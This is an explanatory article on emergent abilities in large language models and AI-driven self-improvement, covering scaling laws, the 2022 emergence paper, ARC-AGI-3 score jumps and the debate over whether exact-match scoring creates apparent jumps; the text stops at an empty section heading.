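# Emergent abilities and self-improvement in AI systems: what is documented and what is disputed

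## What "emergence" and "self-improvement" mean

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), emergence usually means that large models have an ability that smaller models of the same kind lack, and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller ones. Self-improvement means that AI systems do part of the work of making better AI systems. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, and in 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson published the essay that much of the discussion of emergence draws on. Today both terms mostly concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether these models' abilities really appear abruptly, and about how much the models speed up AI research. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the terms in different senses.

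### How developers build a language model

A language model predicts text by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set those strengths, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. According to an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the parameters start out random and programmers never adjust them by hand.

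An algorithm adjusts the parameters in a stage called pre-training. It runs a passage through the network, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and changes the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. It then repeats this with the next passage. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

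The penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training loss is the average of these penalties. Researchers who study scaling usually measure this average on text that they kept out of training, so that memorised passages do not lower it.

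Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers make the model more useful by training it further on worked examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. They may also add a scaffold, which is software that lets the model act in steps as an agent, running code or searching the web. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so observers can no longer judge how capable a model is from its parameter count alone.

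Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Training loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, while a benchmark may cover only one kind of task, such as arithmetic or legal questions.

### What the scaling law predicts

Training loss falls in a regular way as models grow. The basic scaling law is

loss = (c / N)^α + constant

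where N is the number of parameters, c is a fitted number that sets the scale, and the exponent α fixes how quickly the loss falls. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established the pattern by training models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They fitted the first term alone and found an α of about 0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. A tenfold increase cuts it by 16%, and to halve it a developer would need roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

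The formula holds only when the model has enough data and training time that its size is the bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar curves for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for training compute (exponent 0.050). Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues.

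Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their range, but they noted that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero. The constant in the formula allows for this. Some loss is unavoidable because text can reasonably continue in many ways after words like "she moved to", and no predictor can reliably predict which one the writer chose. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the constant with the loss of the best possible predictor, which scaling cannot improve on, and the power law describes only the loss above that constant.

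The law is fitted to data, not proved mathematically. Different experimental conditions can give different slopes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model. Still, the law has held across a very wide range of sizes, and companies rely on it to decide how much to spend on a training run.

A model's average loss does not show which abilities it has. Answers to sums make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could go from very poor to excellent at addition while its average loss barely changed. The loss can also fall smoothly even if many individual abilities appear abruptly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes an argument for this from earlier theoretical work. If a model must learn many separate tasks, a few common and most rare, and the task weights follow a power law, then the overall loss also follows a power law, even if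 the model learns each task all at once. This is mathematically possible, but real models may not learn that way.

Performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026). *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple line, after suitable transformation of the scores, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. The 39% figure does not measure how common emergent abilities are, because performance can fit a line poorly without jumping suddenly. It does suggest that a developer who can forecast the next model's loss still knows rather little about what that model will be able to do.

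### Three senses of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the current debate by defining an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. Plotted against scale, performance stays close to chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, as it did for three-digit addition. Scale here means training compute or the number of parameters, which give similar curves because most developers had increased both roughly in proportion.

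Wei and colleagues do not treat an ability's threshold as fixed, partly because better data might lower it. Scale also can't be captured by a single number. For example, Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but used about as much training compute.

The short form of this definition requires only that an ability be absent at one scale and present at another, so it also covers abilities that develop gradually. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at age five but acquired them through small, accumulating improvements. Critics dispute the stronger claim that the change is sudden and unpredictable, mainly by arguing that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look abrupt.

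A looser usage applies the word to anything a model can do without being explicitly trained to do it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites work that calls numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning emergent on this basis. But pre-training explicitly targets only the prediction of the next token, so nearly everything a base model does would qualify. CSET accepts this and describes emergence as the rule in deep learning, since people design only the structure of the network and the training algorithm. Emergence in this sense is real, but it does not imply that an ability depends on scale or was surprising. It is also hard to verify, because outsiders seldom know what the training text contained, and the text may have included many examples of a task that nobody meant to teach. Popular accounts have stretched the idea further,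 as when the television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills, which was never part of any scientific definition.

Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, uses "emergence" in an older and stricter sense. Wei and colleagues trace their definition to Anderson's essay "More Is Different", by way of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and take from it the idea that a change in quantity can bring a change in quality. Standard examples are the shininess of gold and the wetness of water, which a single atom or molecule lacks. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) treats this kind of novelty, where the whole has a property that its parts lack, as the defining feature. Writers on emergence have often added unpredictability and discontinuity, but McKenzie finds that nobody has established either as necessary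 or sufficient.

Krakauer and colleagues ask for something more specific. To predict how water flows through a pipe, an engineer could in principle track the position and momentum of every molecule. In practice the engineer uses fluid dynamics, which needs only a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, and which works without any reference to molecules. For Krakauer and colleagues, the minimum sign of emergence is a new and much shorter description of this kind that still predicts what the system does. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

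- a new internal organisation that arises as the system grows
- a rapid change of phase that brings such an organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system puts to use
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the reuse of what the system learned on one task to solve others

They see "no requirement for discontinuity", so a language model could improve smoothly and still show emergence if its inner workings had reorganised into something simpler. Its performance could also jump without emergence. For example, adding the last control loop to a computer program that doesn't work without it can raise the program's score from zero to full marks, but no new level of description has appeared.

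Benchmark scores are therefore insufficient evidence, and researchers have to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues discuss one candidate, OthelloGPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found what appeared to be a representation of the board inside the model, which nobody had given it. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this example because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model relies on it to choose legal moves. They also doubt the comparison with freezing water, because temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model combines a vast body of human writing with billions of parameters that training has adjusted individually.

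Their standard suits the question of how a model works. It is less useful to someone who worries that the next model might suddenly be able to break into computer networks. That person needs to know whether the ability will arrive without warning, not whether it has a simple internal description. Wei and colleagues' definition is the relevant one for forecasting, and it is what "emergent ability" normally means when used without qualification.

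### Degrees of self-improvement

In its weakest sense, self-improvement means that AI assists researchers. A model writes part of the code or finds an error, and a person decides what to do at each step. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who said that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon".

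A stronger degree is the automation of whole research tasks, in which an agent receives a goal, writes the code, runs the experiment and fixes what goes wrong. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments and people directing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 calls this growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation that needs no human intervention. According to the institute, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

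In the strongest degree of self-improvement, gains compound because each improved system is better than its predecessor at producing the next improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* emphasizes the improved version making further improvements. This differs slightly from the British definition, and a process can meet one definition without meeting the other. If AI systems designed their successors with no human help, but the first successor was 10% better at research, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the process would be fully automatic but would level off about a fifth above where it began. A team of people could also use AI tools to build better tools, then use those to build better ones still, and their progress could accelerate with humans involved throughout. Compounding matters more to the pace of progress than the absence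 of people, so "recursive self-improvement" is most useful as a name for the compounding loop.

The classic argument for such a loop comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed every human in all intellectual activities, including designing machines, it could design a better machine than any human could. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The inference is hard to fault if one grants the premise, but it does not establish how much better each machine would be than the last or how long it would take to build, and the explosion depends on both. The argument also starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, whereas present systems entered AI research by taking over parts of it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), which grew out of an expert workshop, reports that leading companies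 already use each generation of systems to help build the next, and that there is disagreement about how far this could go.

### Why the two questions belong together

Emergence and self-improvement are mostly studied separately, but both bear on whether AI progress is smooth enough to predict. Forecasters extrapolate from small models to large ones, which by definition fails for emergent abilities. They also extrapolate from past years to future ones, which a compounding loop of self-improvement would undermine. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. People did most of the research behind these trends. If AI systems did much more of it, algorithmic progress could speed up, and a forecast that assumed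 a constant rate would be too low.

The questions are also connected more directly, because skill at AI research is itself an ability that models may acquire gradually or abruptly. If it grows gradually, companies and governments should see research speed up gradually and have some time to respond. They would have less time if it appeared abruptly, and the AI Security Institute already warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and test safeguards against it.

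## Abilities that appeared abruptly in larger models

The case for abrupt abilities began with language models that companies built between 2020 and 2022. Wei and colleagues collected published test results, rather than training their own models, and plotted each score against the model's scale. Most results came from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A family is a set of models that one developer built at several sizes in much the same way. The smallest model had 2.1 million parameters and took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. The largest, a version of PaLM, had 540 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

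Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training on the task. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent only if models below the threshold scored near chance. They set no numerical cut-off for "near" because they thought any cut-off would be as subjective as their own judgement. For the largest group of tasks, two of the researchers classified the curves by hand and labelled a task emergent only when both were confident.

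### Four examples from 2022

Arithmetic is the best-known case. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and on three-digit addition the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version reached 80% (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*). Wei and colleagues put GPT-3's threshold at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Addition and subtraction with four or five digits needed the largest version. LaMDA began to succeed on a similar set of sums only at about 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP.

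In word unscrambling, the model has to restore a word whose letters have been shuffled, and only an exact answer counts. LaMDA models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters got almost none right. Models began to succeed at around the same scale as in arithmetic.

MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Guessing scores 25%. Gopher models with up to 7 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. DeepMind's results included no Gopher model between those two sizes, which differ by a factor of 40, so what looks like a leap on a graph could have been a steady climb. GPT-3 has a similar gap, since its largest version is 13 times the size of the next largest.

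Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique in which the solved examples in the prompt include the working, so the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it does nothing, or does harm, below a certain scale. On mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only from LaMDA's 68-billion-parameter version upwards, at about 10²³ FLOP. When researchers instead trained LaMDA models to write out their working for eight-digit addition, writing out the steps helped from 40 million parameters.

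Developers sometimes mistakenly blame a model's design for a failure when the model is just too small. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without the major design changes they had suggested.

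### Smooth tasks and the predictable average

These examples are a selection. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks submitted by researchers across the field, gives a broader picture. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of the tasks and classed 67 as emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Performance on another 58 improved smoothly with scale. On 45, no model did better than guessing. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, mostly because the scores were noisy or unrelated to model size, and on five of them larger models did worse.

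The tasks that improved smoothly included general knowledge, unit conversion, counting objects, answering questions about a conversation and simple arithmetic, although a modified arithmetic task was on the emergent list. Closely related skills could therefore follow different curves, and the scoring rule may explain some of the difference. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in the keywords that contributors had attached to their tasks. Tasks about analogies and emotional understanding were among the most often emergent, while mathematics had a relatively low share. It would have been hard to predict from these results which of the 45 flat tasks would improve next.

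Ganguli and colleagues had drawn attention to this problem a few months earlier. They argue that predictable loss makes a larger training run a safer investment, but that the developer cannot predict which specific abilities the model will gain, including harmful ones. They compare performance on a single task to daily weather, which varies more than seasonal averages do. The comparison shows how loss can be predictable even when performance on a single task is not. But weather fluctuates in both directions, so the comparison does not explain why a score should stay at zero across several orders of magnitude of scale and then rise.

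The evidence also varies in strength. Besides addition and MMLU, it includes Google models that wrote short programs. The share of programs that solved the problem rose very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then went from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. Improvement was faster over that last step, but the score only grew roughly in proportion to model size.

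An ability can also surprise researchers, at any scale, because nobody had tried the right prompt. People can give a language model any input, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it in the right way. Researchers were still publishing new prompting techniques that worked on GPT-3 two years after its release.

### Thresholds that moved

Abilities that first appeared at 68 or 175 billion parameters soon appeared in other models at smaller sizes, which suggests that the threshold doesn't depend on the task alone. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not. It had used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. PaLM's training text contained more code and more languages, and numbers were split into individual digits. Wei and colleagues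 list these differences as possible reasons, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate their effects.

Chinchilla roughly matched Gopher on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters. DeepMind had trained it on about four times as much text, so the amount of compute at which the ability appeared was nearly the same.

Later work produced instruction following in smaller models. In the first experiments, training on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only from about 68 billion. Another group soon obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback, and human raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models.

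Size still matters when data, architecture and training are fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM could answer questions in Persian, but the 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the same data, could not. The size at which an ability appears depends on the model's data, architecture and training.

Changing how a model is built and trained can greatly reduce the size it needs for a task, as happened with one of the BIG-bench tasks on which larger models had shown no improvement. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on coloured grids that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In 2022 no language model in the survey did better than chance, including PaLM with 540 billion parameters. The puzzles' designers have since replaced them with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which people take about ten times as long per puzzle. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won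 the annual ARC competition with a model of 4 billion parameters that solved 24% of this harder set. A year later a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on its public leaderboard, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

These were competition entries, and the Nvidia team had trained its model on artificially generated puzzles. The results show that PaLM lacked something other than size, but not that a tiny general-purpose model can match a large one.

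### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The most discussed jump of 2026 came on the third version of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games that the foundation's staff made by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first exposure. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games.

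The score rewards efficiency. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

where the human figure is that of a slightly better than average player. A model that needs twice as many actions earns 25% for the level, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels carry more weight than early ones, and small caps stop a very fast solution from distorting the total.

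When the foundation released the test in March, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's successive models then scored as follows:

| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard one, which the foundation uses to compare companies, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted one keeps the model's reasoning and condenses the history when it grows long. OpenAI no longer leads on the standard set-up, where Faisal reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

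The models' behaviour changed along with the scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined two models from the spring that still scored under 1%. They often noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. Sometimes they mistook the game for another one from their training data, or cleared a level without learning anything from it. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra was writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

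Squaring efficiency makes the upper part of the rise in scores look steeper. For a model that finishes every level, going from one fifth of human efficiency to two fifths adds 12 points, while going from four fifths to full efficiency adds 36. The scores started near zero because the March models were failing to finish most levels, not because of squaring. A model that finished every level would score roughly 4% even at its slowest, because the foundation stops a run at about five times the human number of actions.

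### Why a jump between generations is weaker evidence

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities by scale, so testing their definition requires models that differ in little else. The GPT-3 models come close, since OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens. The LaMDA models are a weaker test because arithmetic appeared between the 29-billion-parameter and 69-billion-parameter versions, and Google trained the larger one on more than twice as much text (292 billion tokens versus 132 billion).

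The ARC-AGI-3 scores are even further from a controlled comparison. They are ordered by release date, and a company can change nearly everything about a model between releases.

Training data is one possible explanation. The foundation believes that developers' training data already covered the two earlier versions of its test, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning even though the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer could also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct ones, millions of times. This would be harder for the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, because its unpublished games deliberately differ from the public ones, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

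Post-training can matter more than size. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the original ARC puzzles stayed below 20% until 2024, even though models had grown enormously by then. The foundation attributes the later rise to models that reason at length before answering. In March 2026, it found that the latest base models without such reasoning still did poorly.

The scaffold around a model can change its score without any change to the model. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condensed its long histories, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used software that has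 the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. This software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% in the official set-up to 95.35%, although the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

Such gains do not always carry over to other tasks. In the foundation's early trials, a hand-built scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but its score on another game stayed at 0%.

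Performance also depends on how much reasoning a model does when it is used. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard while running on a single graphics processor. Its open model has 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as the largest GPT-3, which could only guess at the original ARC puzzles. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices together, not to any single component.

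The scaffold results suggest that part of the September jump was less sudden than it looks. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol already showed most of the required ability when run with suitable software, at least on the easier public games. GPT-6 Astra may partly have learned to do itself what that software did for its predecessor. In its original paper, the foundation had similarly expected the most general ideas from scaffolds to become part of the models. To find out how much scale contributed, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe and run them all in the same set-up at the same effort.

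Whatever caused the increase, evaluators had little time to plan for it. Scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, and the standard scores up to July gave little sign that this would happen.

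## Whether the jumps come from the way ability is scored

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8% to 80% under a scoring rule that counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. An answer with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as gibberish. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. BIG-bench's creators had already noticed that accuracy on a task could jump while the loss on it did not. Schaeffer and his co-authors turned this observation into a small mathematical model and tested its predictions.

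### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss on a task falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows:

loss = (c / N)^α

This version leaves out the constant, because a sum has only one right answer and a good enough model could predict it with almost no loss. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability of the right token,

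p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(c / N)^α)

and p climbs smoothly towards 1. Exact match is a score that counts an answer only if every token of it is right. If an answer has L tokens, and the model has the same independent chance p of getting each one right, then

exact match ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of each token being right (p) | Wrong tokens in an average answer | Exact match (p^10) | Right answers expected in a test of 100 |
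|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 90 |

Raising per-token accuracy, p, from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five wrong tokens in an average ten-token answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only 1.5 more wrong tokens but adds 49 points. A plot of exact match therefore shows a flat stretch and then a steep climb, even though p rises smoothly.

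Schaeffer and colleagues contrast exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens that need to be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the right one. This distance is roughly L(1 − p), shown in the second column of the table, so it falls linearly as p rises.

They concede that the independence assumption is false. For example, a model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong together. Multiplying the chances still works if each is the chance of getting a token right when all the earlier ones were right. But those chances differ from token to token, so a single p raised to the power L is only an approximation.

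A small test can also hide differences between weak models. A test of 100 questions measures accuracy only in steps of 1%. A model whose true rate is 0.001 will score zero on it about 90% of the time. Weaker models with a p of 0.3 or 0.4 will almost certainly score zero as well, even though the three models differ clearly in skill. On a test of 10,000 questions, the best of the three would get about ten right. Gaps between model sizes can also make improvement look more sudden. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI offered outside users no GPT-3 model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

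Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because the answer may be a single token. The usual rule gives full marks if the model puts its highest probability on the right option. A model that gives the right option 30% and a wrong one 34% scores zero, but moving a few percentage points from the wrong option to the right one would earn full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the model as having a continuous score Z, with the benchmark reporting only how often Z exceeds a threshold τ. Each question therefore flips suddenly, but the average over thousands of questions jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model size. The scoring explanation must therefore assume that the questions are similarly hard for the model, which it doesn't need to assume for long exact answers.

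### Rescoring GPT-3's sums

To test the mathematical model on real outputs, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples. Under exact match, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size. Using more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest model gave exactly right answers at a rate above chance. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

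Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one edit away but off by 7,000. They also object to how the larger test was plotted. The curve looks smooth on a logarithmic vertical axis, but accuracy on some of the sums still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% at the last step. And the paper says that the data "qualitatively" match the mathematical model, without a statistical test of the fit.

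Schaeffer and colleagues used edit distance to measure whether the outputs were changing gradually, and for that purpose it does not matter that 2724 is a bad answer. The small number of models is a bigger problem. There are only four points, with a 26-fold gap before the last, so the data cannot show whether the curve is smooth or bends suddenly in that gap.

GPT-3's published scores on three-digit addition also allow a rough check of how much the scoring rule explains by itself. If the exact-match score is the probability of the whole correct answer, its negative logarithm is the total loss on that answer. A score of 8% at 13 billion parameters means a loss of about 2.5, and 80% at 175 billion means about 0.22. The loss fell about elevenfold while the number of parameters rose about thirteenfold, which implies an exponent α of roughly 0.9. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues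 had found for text in general, the same increase in size would have raised the score from 8% to only about 13%.

This calculation ignores differences between questions, but the discrepancy is too large for that to matter much. The scoring rule can explain the shape of the curve only if the loss on sums fell far faster than the loss on ordinary text, though it may have fallen smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues use their power law only as an illustration and do not claim that every task shares the general exponent. But p^L does not explain why a model would suddenly learn addition ten times as fast, on this measure, as everything else.

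### Which metrics produce the jumps

If an ability really appears at a certain scale, it should show up under any reasonable way of scoring it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked across BIG-bench, where many tasks have several metrics. For each combination of task, metric and model family they computed an emergence score, which BIG-bench's creators had devised:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / typical step between neighbouring model sizes

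with a minus sign if performance fell with scale. A high score means that most of the change happened in one step. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's contributors preferred, at most five showed any sign of emergence. The researchers also checked a list of emergent tasks that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, had labelled by hand. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the claims on it.

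The 92% figure is suggestive, but a metric used on most tasks would account for most of the claims whatever caused the jumps. The same tasks were often scored with other metrics too, and those scores did not jump, which is stronger evidence. This result depends on what counts as a jump. According to Berti and colleagues, the paper required an emergence score above 100. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5.

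Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some combinations of task, metric and model family would show an abrupt rise by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper rounds this up to a million). Anyone who picks out the striking curves to publish has to allow for chance results, as researchers in other fields do when they test many hypotheses at once.

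"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescores the LaMDA models' answers directly, which is possible because BIG-bench includes their outputs. It takes tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice accuracy and shows that the jumps disappear under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities the model gives to the options.

### Making jumps on purpose

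Nobody had reported emergent abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create some by changing only the metric. They trained autoencoders, small networks that compress and then reconstruct images, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the networks by the share of images whose error fell below a fixed cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

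Two more experiments used handwriting. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, improved gradually at classifying single handwritten characters, but a jump appeared when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole series of images right. The same change in scoring produced a jump in an older type of network that read handwritten digits. In an interview for AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda called this the reverse of the language experiments, in which they had started with a harsh metric and softened it.

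These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but they do not identify the cause of any particular jump in a language model. The researchers chose their cut-offs to produce the effect, whereas exact match is a natural way to grade an arithmetic answer.

### When partial success is worth nothing

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the critics that, for many tasks, exact match measures what people care about. A user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, he wrote, and nobody can say in a principled way how much credit 37 deserves. Miranda disagrees, at least about what it means to have an ability, arguing that a school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks and no teacher concludes that the pupil can't do arithmetic.

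Partial credit and exact match measure partly different things. Partial credit is the better guide to what a model has learned, while exact match is better for judging whether its answer is usable.

Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete in training. The height the athlete can jump rises steadily, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes quickly from almost nothing to near certainty. Barak accepts that many of the published jumps in ability arise this way, but denies that all emergence is a mirage, because many real tasks also have a threshold for success. A long chain of reasoning, for example, works only if every step does. The p^L formula then describes the task itself, and the steep curve accurately shows when the model becomes useful or dangerous.

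Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system that manages each step 80% of the time completes 11% of its attempts, and one that manages each step 95% of the time completes 60%. But with ten independent attempts, the weaker system has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that can notice and correct its own mistakes also does better than multiplying the step success rates would predict. So how sharp the threshold is depends on how many attempts the situation allows and how serious a failure is.

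Barak also objects that a researcher can predict p^L only after breaking the task into steps and measuring the success rate on each. For many tasks, nobody knows the right steps until somebody has solved the task. A developer might predict a future model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute will not.

Wei similarly argues that a metric that improves steadily would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but in 2023 he had not seen good evidence of this. His own team had found that the loss on a task often improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance, but they had not been able to use this to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

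### Abilities that begin at a particular loss

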